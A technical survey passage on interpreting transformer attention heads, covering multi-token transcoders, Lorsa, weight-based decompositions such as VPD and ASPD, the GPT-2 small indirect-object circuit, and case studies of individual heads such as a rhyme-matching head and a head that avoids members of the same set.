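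Coefficients may be negative. Jermyn and colleagues found many features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. If the activations at five positions are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, subtracting the previous activation from each gives 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, which marks where the feature begins and ends. Jermyn and colleagues suggested that these features might work like edge detectors in image processing, but did not establish what the model uses them for.

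Transcoders with 100,000 features were trained on an 18-layer model. Many of the features had clear patterns. One, for example, attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads.

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature can use only one head. At the same error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also attended more often between apparently unrelated tokens. They counted this as moderate evidence for attention superposition and reported "significant evidence" overall.

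The later statement by Luger and colleagues seems to conflict with this, but it applies a higher standard of evidence. A confirmed case would require tracing one behaviour through several heads, whereas the transcoder comparison shows that mixing heads allows a shorter description of the layer. A feature that can mix heads also has more freedom to fit the output, and some of the improvement may come from that.

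Multi-token transcoders take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct the patterns from pairs of query and key features, with one query direction and one key direction in each pair. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and no version closely matched the original patterns with few active features. The team suspected that one direction each for the query and the key might not be enough.

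### One behaviour or many pieces

Attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all give each unit a single output direction. Luger and colleagues object that this breaks up behaviours that need many directions, such as copying or succession (continuing "Monday" with "Tuesday" or 1 with 2). A head that copies any token must preserve the differences between tokens, which takes many dimensions. These substitutes represent such a head as a collection of units, one for "you", one for last names, and so on. A reader may then miss that the units all follow the same rule.

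He and colleagues had already argued for one-dimensional outputs on the grounds that, if the residual stream represents each feature as a direction, a unit that reads and writes one direction involves only one or a few features. They also point out that Lorsa heads with shared query and key weights often have related but distinct functions, so a reader could recover some of the common rule by inspecting such a group as a whole. This doesn't always work, since some groups show no clear connection in meaning.

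Jermyn and colleagues also grouped transcoder features by how much they rely on each original head. They found a smooth range of group sizes, however many groups they asked for, rather than the few large groups and many tiny ones we might expect if copying needs many dimensions and skip-trigrams only one. Behaviours may therefore form a continuum from narrow to broad, with no obvious point to stop splitting them.

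Their abandoned replacement layer had a more direct answer. It could use heads of any rank, and training penalised each head by

$$\bigl(\|W_{QK}\|_*\,\|W_{OV}\|_*\bigr)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Take β = 0.75 and let every singular value be 1. One head that implements four independent skip-trigrams costs (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8, but four separate heads cost only 4, so the penalty favours splitting. An induction head that matches along four directions and copies along four others also costs 8. To replace it with rank-1 heads, one would need a head for each of the 16 combinations, at a total cost of 16, so the penalty favours keeping it whole. This is the behaviour one would want, but they could not get the layer to train well.

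### Why matching the output is not enough

A substitute can reproduce a layer's output without working the way the layer does. Suppose a head copies two-dimensional vectors unchanged, and those vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and sometimes their sum, (1, 1). Two units are enough to reproduce its output, one for each coordinate. But a substitute limited to one active unit at a time could add a third to copy (1, 1), which reads and writes along (0.71, 0.71).

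| Copied vector | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output of the strongest unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | (1, 1) |

The substitute imitates the head perfectly and uses fewer active units, but the original head does nothing special when both coordinates are present. An interpretation of the third unit would therefore describe the substitute, not the original head. In the extreme case, a substitute could have a separate unit for every example in its training data.

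In practice, substitutes also leave errors, which may contain important behaviour. In one test, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the original layer's output unexplained. When He and colleagues fixed its query and key weights at the original values, the figure rose to 12.4%. They concluded that Lorsa learns something the original weights don't capture. But attention patterns that fit the output better may show less accurately where the original model attended.

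### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition cuts up the model's own weight matrices instead of training a new layer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) at the company Goodfire. It writes each matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c v_c\,u_c^\top + \Delta$$

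Each subcomponent reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, and Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. Singular value decomposition also produces a sum of this form, but its directions must be orthogonal. VPD allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and selects them by their effect on the model's output.

A small network learns to predict the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). To test the predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ anywhere between $g_c$ and 1 and measures how far the model's output distribution moves from the original. A necessary subcomponent therefore stays on, while a removable one may be on, off or in between. The complete training loss is

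$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The first two terms measure the change in output, one with masks chosen to maximize that change and one with random masks. The third keeps the number of important subcomponents low. The fourth discourages subcomponents that are important on many tokens, since these may combine unrelated functions. The last keeps the remainder small.

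Testing masks in any combination rules out the third unit in the copying example. If VPD declared only the third unit necessary for the vector (1, 1), the other two would be removable. A permitted mask could then leave them on, and the output would be (2, 2). Because of this testing, VPD also has to treat parts that cancel each other out as important. If one subcomponent writes 5 and another writes −5 along the same direction, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output.

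Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they had trained. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. An average token needed 205 of them. When they increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold in separate runs, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas in comparable substitutes for MLPs, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

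The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each at a random permitted strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

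With only the important subcomponents on, loss rises by 0.23, and the model predicts no better than the original did after an eighth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient, and the search for damaging masks is a tougher test. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions no longer resembled the original's. The researchers argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but this result makes it hard to claim that every subcomponent marked as removable really is.

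### Attention behaviours that span heads

In a standard model, the query matrices of all heads in a layer form one large matrix, and so do the key matrices. VPD decomposes these large matrices, so a subcomponent can extend over several heads. The QK matrix of each head becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c}\sum_{c'} \bigl(u_{Q,c}^h \cdot u_{K,c'}^h\bigr)\; v_{Q,c}\, v_{K,c'}^\top$$

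All heads in the layer share the reading directions $v_{Q,c}$ and $v_{K,c'}$, and only the strength of each pair, the number in brackets, differs between them. With rotary position encoding, the strength also depends on the distance between the tokens. The second of the model's four layers uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, so 720 pairs describe the attention scores of all six heads, apart from the remainder. Bushnaq and colleagues examined the following pairs in detail.

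| Query subcomponent responds to | Key subcomponent responds to | Resulting attention |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every token | Nearly every token | To recent tokens |
| Nearly every token | Punctuation, line breaks, words such as "and" | To the last boundary in the text, at distances that vary by head |
| "Is", "seems" and similar verbs | "It" | From the verb back to "it" |
| "Is", "seems" and similar verbs | "There", "here", "it" | From the verb back to "there" or a similar word |

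The first pair produces previous-token attention. One head in the layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token and looks like an ordinary previous-token head, but several others attend to that token too. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on this attention. The heads seem to copy largely different information from the tokens they attend to, so they are probably not duplicates.

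This is good evidence that one mechanism in the weights can control attention in several heads, but it doesn't meet the standard for attention superposition described above. The previous-token head is recognisable on its own, and Bushnaq and colleagues use the term only for layers that perform more computations than they have heads.

The "it" and "there" pairs are less precise than their descriptions suggest. A verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. It isn't clear whether a larger model or a later layer would pair these words more accurately.

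### Decomposing weights with the help of activations

VPD learns from changes in the model's final output, which is a weak signal for a matrix many layers below. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, proposed a method in September that learns from the matrix's own output. Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD) trains an SAE on the residual stream together with a set of rank-1 weight components. Each component has a matching feature and is on only when that feature is active. If *x* and *y* are the matrix's input and output, and *r* is the residual stream vector, the loss is

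$$\mathcal{L} = \Bigl\|y - \sum_c g_c\,(x \cdot v_c)\,u_c\Bigr\|^2 + \lambda\,\|r - \hat{r}\|^2$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if feature *c* is active and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{r}$ is the vector rebuilt from the features. On average, 32 components are on at a time.

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder, which ties each component's reading direction to its feature. They tested one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four texts in which a component was active and one text from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20.

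| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

VPD did no better than chance on Gemma and barely better on Qwen, and ignoring its low-importance components did not help. In another test, Cao and colleagues removed the components that most affected a chosen feature. On Qwen, this was 6.7 times as selective for ASPD, and 0.9 times for VPD, as removing random components.

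ASPD clearly scales better in these tests, though its developers ran the comparison, and VPD might do better with more tuning for large models. ASPD also drops two requirements that made VPD attractive, because adding them gave mixed or worse results. It doesn't require that inactive components can be removed in any combination without harm, or that the components add up to the original matrix. Its components may therefore be easier to interpret but less faithful. For Qwen, the test covered only one attention output matrix, which doesn't determine where a head attends. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, and found pairs of query and key components in heads known from the indirect-object task.

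### Attention designed to be readable

Another option is to train a model that needs no substitute. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, changes only the values of a head, by passing each entry through a sigmoid:

$$v_j = \sigma(x_j W_V)$$

Every entry then lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a detector, with 1 meaning that some property is clearly present at the token. Additional training penalties push the detectors to be active in few contexts and to take values near 0 or 1. A second design combines detectors into logical operations, such as "A and B" or "A but not B".

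Oskin leaves the output matrix unconstrained. He first tried tying a head's output to the vocabulary so that it would always translate into tokens, but the head learned to write the same thing everywhere, because a constant that promotes common words was the easiest way to lower the loss.

In five designs with 125 million parameters, between 44% and 62% of the value entries became selective detectors. The share was highest in the deepest layers, at 70% to 95%, and some entries there responded to recognisable categories such as people or abstract concepts. The designs were about as accurate as a conventional model on standard language tests.

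The change has drawbacks. The design that applies a sigmoid to all heads was worse at predicting the final words of passages in LAMBADA, a test that requires broad context. Some mixtures of sigmoid and conventional heads failed to train at all. In models that also had readable MLPs, the attention values in early layers became constant. Each result comes from a single training run at one small scale, so it is unclear whether these problems would be worse in larger models. The queries and keys remain conventional because Oskin considers attention patterns already readable, so explaining why a head attends to a token is no easier than before.

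## The same heads examined by several methods

Papers on attention heads usually test a method on heads the researchers chose themselves, which makes the methods hard to compare. The heads that GPT-2 small uses for the indirect-object task are an exception, because researchers have applied successive new methods to them. Luger and colleagues also applied several methods to each of four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

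### Finding heads by patching

The indirect-object task is to supply the name that occurs only once, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built such sentences from 15 templates and random names. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

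Activation patching compares two prompts. Here the second prompt has the same structure as the original but uses three different names, for example "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", so neither of the first two names is a clear answer. The researcher runs the model on this prompt and saves every head's output, then runs it on the original prompt and replaces one head's output with the saved one. If the logit difference falls, that head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

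A patched output, unlike a zero, is one that the head actually produces for this kind of sentence. But the result depends on the second prompt. If "Tom" replaced "Paul", both prompts would contain a repeated name. A head that only signals that a name is repeated would then produce nearly the same output for both, so patching it would change little.

The drop also combines the head's direct effect on the logits with its effect on later heads. Wang and colleagues separated the two with a variant called path patching. To measure how an early head affects the query of a later one, for example, they proceeded as follows:

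1. Run the model on both prompts and save all head outputs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the early head's output from the second prompt, holding every other head at its original output. Record the query that the later head would compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more, change only that query, and measure the logit difference.

The search began with the heads that affect the logits directly, then moved to the heads that affect those, and so on towards the input. It identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. The table gives each head's layer and number.

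| Group | Heads | Attention in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, less clearly 0.10 | Second "John" to first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5 and one in layer 6, less clearly 5.8 and 5.9 | Second "John" to "went" | Supply the same signal by another route |
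| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" to second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Varies | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. Patching identified them, and their attention patterns suggested that they copy the correct name, which receives 59% of their attention on average. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding. For all three name movers, the name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This result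 agrees with the patching and the attention patterns, and it does not depend on where the heads attend in the task.

The S-inhibition heads were harder to interpret, because their attention patterns show only that they read from the second "John". Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first mention. They wrote prompts in which one or both of these differed, and patched the outputs of all four heads from those prompts into the original run. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

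| Name in the signal | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative value means that the model prefers the wrong name. The table is close to a sum of two separate effects:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$$

where *p* is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and *n* is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. Most of the position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched those heads from prompts with altered positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads.

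Induction heads normally raise the logit of the token they attend to, but here that token is "went", which is useless for the task. Their output instead serves as a pointer to an earlier name. Kissane and colleagues' later comparison of two induction heads may explain why 5.5 belongs to the circuit and 5.1 does not. Head 5.1 generally needs two consecutive tokens to match, and the word before "John" usually differs between the two mentions.

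### Testing the circuit

To test whether the 26 heads are enough, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each of the remaining heads with its average over sentences containing three different names. The logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer, within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, although it leaves out heads that plainly affect the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the effect should be the same in both. It was roughly the same for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the circuit and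 the full model up to 3.09 apart, most of the original logit difference, so the full model must have other ways of finding the name.

The backup heads are one example. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that the model compensated because it had been trained with dropout, but McGrath and colleagues later found compensation in models trained without it. Of the eight backups, four behave much like name movers in the intact model, two attend equally to both names, and two favour the repeated one.

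A better test of an explanation is whether it predicts a failure nobody has looked for. If the model relies on detecting repeats, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two mentions of John makes both names occur twice. On such texts, the model ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23.4% of the time. With an extra mention of John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this example without knowing the circuit.

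The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first together made the model unable to do the task.

### Before or after "and"

Wang and colleagues did not know how the model represents the position of the first "John". They expected the model to represent it mainly as the distance between the two mentions, because adding text at the start of the prompt had no effect. However, adding text there also preserves every other relation between the names.

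Kissane and colleagues studied this question using sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs. To find out which layers they could study, they first replaced each layer's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction. For layers 1 to 6, the model still did the task about as well. In layer 0 and the later layers, the reconstruction lost too much information, so the method could not describe what the S-inhibition heads or name movers write.

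In layer 5, hundreds of features were active at the second mention of the repeated name, but removing them one at a time showed that only three mattered much. All three respond to repeated words. Two are active when the first mention came before "and", and the third is active when it came after. They come mainly from head 5.5, whose attention pattern looks like ordinary induction in both cases.

The autoencoder only suggested this account, so the researchers tested it without the autoencoder. They changed all the names and added filler at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". When they patched in the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 from these prompts, the model kept about 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the outputs counts as 0%. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%.

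The first result rules out distance as the main signal. The second shows that it matters whether the word is "and", so the model doesn't use only the order of the names. The remaining 43% is harder to interpret because zeroing also removes any constant input that the later layers normally receive. Ge and colleagues independently found features related to "and" in the same task.

Kissane and colleagues then followed the signal through head 8.6 to the queries of name mover 9.9. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in this part of the attention scores. When the repeated name came after "and", the pairs lowered the score for the name after "and", as one would expect of an inhibition head, but when it came before "and", they raised the score for the name after "and", which is then the correct answer. The label "S-inhibition" therefore describes only part of what 8.6 does, even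 in the task for which Wang and colleagues introduced it.

### Circuits that differ between prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders of the names, which would hide any difference between the two orders. Franco and colleagues developed ACC++, which traces attention along a head's singular vectors and produces a separate circuit for each prompt. They traced circuits for prompts that GPT-2 small answered correctly and grouped the circuits by how many connections they shared. The circuits split cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names. Whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then" made no visible difference. In Pythia-160M, the wording mattered more than the order.

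Franco and colleagues compared one typical circuit from each of the two groups in GPT-2 small to see how the groups differed. Many signals were similar, but those reaching the query of head 9.9 had a negative cosine similarity, meaning the angle between them was more than 90 degrees. The head attends to the right name in both circuits, but in response to different signals.

In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads add a signal at "Kelly" that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because of the match. This agrees well with the autoencoder result that 8.6 helps 9.9 find the name after "and" when the answer comes second. ACC++ reached the same conclusion without a trained dictionary, using directions from the head's own weights.

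The autoencoder features and the ACC++ descriptions agree less when the answer comes first. The features then steer attention away from the name after "and", while the descriptions mention only vague cues such as a "structural or sequence-completing token". Franco and colleagues regard the descriptions as only suggestive because they rely on a language model's judgement.

In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese again grouped first by the order of the names and only then by language. Languages with more similar grammar had more similar circuits. The correlation between grammatical distance and circuit distance was 0.83, but there were only six pairs of languages. The components were largely the same in each language, but some of the signals were specific to one language. Patching gives a list of important heads, which would not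 have shown this difference either.

### Splitting head 4.11

Head 4.11 looked like one of the simplest in the circuit because it attends to the previous token. Cao and colleagues split its query and key matrices into rank-1 components and examined its attention from "went" to "John". The four strongest pairs consisted of broad components, which are active on every token of the prompt except the first. These pairs resemble the one that Bushnaq and colleagues found responsible for previous-token attention in their small model.

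Other strong pairs were more specific, combining a query component for tokens that follow a name with a key component for names. Deleting the selected components from the weights weakened attention to the previous token at many positions, and the specific ones had the largest effect on attention from "went" to "John". The head therefore has a general tendency to attend to the previous token and an additional tendency to do so when that token is a name. If we classified the head by counting over a corpus, we would label it positional and miss the second tendency.

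The output side fits the role that Wang and colleagues proposed. Value components for "John" and for names in general activate output components for "follows a name such as John, James or Joan" and "follows a name". Head 5.5 can then read this information from the token "went".

The decomposition was less successful for head 5.5 itself. The strongest pair matched a name at the query position with any token that follows a name, and deleting it removed the induction pattern. But "and" follows "Mary" just as "went" follows "John", so this pair alone cannot explain why the head attends to "went" rather than "and". Cao and colleagues found no component for "the token after John" and suggest that using more components might reveal one.

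Name mover 9.6 shows a similar gap. On the Mary and John prompt, the value component that mattered most represents women. It activates an output component that predicts a woman's name and suppresses one that predicts a man's. This would be enough to choose Mary over John, but GPT-2 small also chooses correctly between Justin and Daniel, whom gender can't distinguish. Wang and colleagues' copying test also shows that name movers pass on individual names. The component is probably a real part of the head that happened to be useful on this prompt.

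Cao and colleagues analysed only this one prompt, so they could not compare the two name orders. Because they also took the heads and token pairs from the earlier circuit, the agreement about the heads' roles is not independent confirmation. Their deletions show what determines a head's attention pattern, but the published edits do not show how much the model's answer depends on that pattern.

### The same heads outside the task

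Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers reduce the loss from confident mistakes by lowering the logit of the favoured name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a more general role for these heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which both suppress tokens that the model is already predicting. In the indirect-object task that token is a name, so "negative name mover" fairly described what the researchers had seen, but the heads are not specific to names.

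This role also explains some of the compensation between heads 10.7 and 11.10. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary", which leaves less of the prediction for 11.10 to suppress, so 11.10 suppresses more when 10.7 is removed. Up to half of 10.7's indirect effect runs through 11.10. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the two heads that stood out most in a weight-based test for copy suppression were also among the three with the most negative effect on the indirect-object task.

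Cao and colleagues later decomposed head 11.10 on the Mary and John prompt and found components related to names and women. Although their method was new, a prompt about names again led to a description in terms of names.

The task may not need anything like 26 heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on nothing but a symbolic version of it, with six possible names and no other words. A single layer with two heads was enough for perfect accuracy, while a model with one head could only narrow the answer to the two names present. The first of the two heads mainly adds the vectors of both names, and the second mainly adds the difference between the correct and the repeated one:

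$$(c + r) + (c - r) = 2c$$

where *c* is the correct name's vector and *r* the repeated one's. The repeated name cancels out.

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex because they are used for many tasks. The re-analyses of GPT-2 small are consistent with this, since hardly any of its heads seem to be used only for this task. But the symbolic version of the task has only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so the tiny model never had to generalise to unseen sequences. Its simplicity may be due as much to the small set of inputs as to the single task.

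### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues worked in the opposite order, starting with ordinary text and using narrower tests only once they had an idea of what a head might do.

Their first head had a fairly high induction score, and some of its behaviour was ordinary induction. But in a passage of verse, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so a match between identical tokens could not explain this. Attributing the attention score to pairs of features showed that a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacted with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

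The output was the same as in literal induction. The head read a feature for "the current token is a line break" and wrote one that promotes a line break. The head is therefore "fuzzy" only on the QK side, which matches sounds instead of words, while the OV side copies. Other heads in the model match words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists.

The question came from the attention pattern and the answer from the attribution, but neither is a controlled test. One controlled test would be to replace "dream" with a word that doesn't rhyme and see whether the attention disappears. The account is still plausible because each half of it has a close counterpart in literal induction heads, whose mechanism researchers have tested in several models.

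### A head for line width, words and years

The second head is the polysemantic line-width head. Earlier work had studied only its attention from one line break to the previous one, which it uses to compute the line's width with help from heads that count characters. Examples from ordinary text showed that it also joins words and years that the tokeniser splits. For instance, 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

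These examples and the separate clusters in the plots are good evidence that the original description covered only one of several functions. Nobody has yet tested this directly by building three heads that each perform one function and checking whether they jointly reproduce the original head.

When the input was a year, the attributions paired a key feature for "1" with a query feature for the three digits that followed. This pairing did not reveal the cutoff after 1986. Luger and colleagues found that error simply by trying each year in a fixed prompt, but they do not explain it.

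### A head for relevant content

The third head carries the answer to multiple-choice questions. The evidence for this is causal, because Kamath and colleagues changed the model's choice by steering the features that the relevant heads use. But none of the texts where this head attended most strongly was a multiple-choice question. Someone who started from those texts would probably not have guessed this role, which by itself gives a poor idea of what the head usually does.

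Attention patterns on ordinary text gave only a vague impression of what the head does, while the attributions suggested a broader role of copying relevant content. But what marks content as relevant differs between contexts. For example, the query feature for answering a multiple-choice question is never active together with the key feature for sentiment classification. The head could therefore have many separate functions that only look alike.

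The main evidence that the head has a single function is that its key weights map these different marks close together. The same comparison for a year feature in the line-width head returned only features about years, as expected if that head has separate functions.

The main obstacle is that "copies relevant content" is too vague to test, because almost any token that a model copies could be called relevant afterwards. With a more precise description, someone could predict the head's attention on new texts and count the wrong predictions. The steering experiments cannot replace this test because they apply only to multiple-choice questions.

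### A head that avoids members of the same set

The fourth head attends mostly between names of places and people. In one text it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks", but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. This suggested that the head does not attend between names that belong together, so Luger and colleagues wrote sentences to test the idea. From "Madrid" the head attended to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

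They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in the same country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head had no preference, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The head does this with query and key weights that reverse the sign of an association already present in the residual stream. With the averages over all countries and all cities subtracted, a country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities was +0.17.

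The head doesn't need to recognise the foreign city at all. Suppose the scores are −2 for each of the country's own cities and 0 for the foreign one, and ignore all other words. The softmax then gives the foreign city

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + 4e^{-2}} \approx 0.65$$

of the attention and about 0.09 to each of the others. Suppressing the four is enough, because the weights have to go somewhere. GPT-2's head L1H5 uses a similar reversal to avoid copies of the same word, but this head avoids whatever belongs to the same set.

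For sentences of this form, the evidence is about as strong as it can be for a single head, with many controlled inputs and an explanation from the weights. But when Luger and colleagues went back to ordinary text, many examples did not fit. Some were not about places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out.

One of the puzzling examples came from a text about a trip to Zambia. The head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. Attribution showed that the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at the query position and a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written the Zambia feature to the position of "a". The link is therefore an example of K-composition, which a reader could not infer from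 the word "a" alone.

To test this explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27. Most of the fall therefore occurs with a typical replacement, and only the difference between 0.27 and 0.08 is good evidence that the head avoids a match with Zambia. It is still unclear why the weight was so much higher with Ivory Coast than with the typical country.

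Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of what the head does with places, and that this doesn't fully explain even those examples. The 98% figure describes the head's behaviour on sentences designed to isolate one mechanism. It doesn't measure how much of the head's attention on ordinary text the mechanism explains, which would require a sample of ordinary text and a rule precise enough to apply to it.
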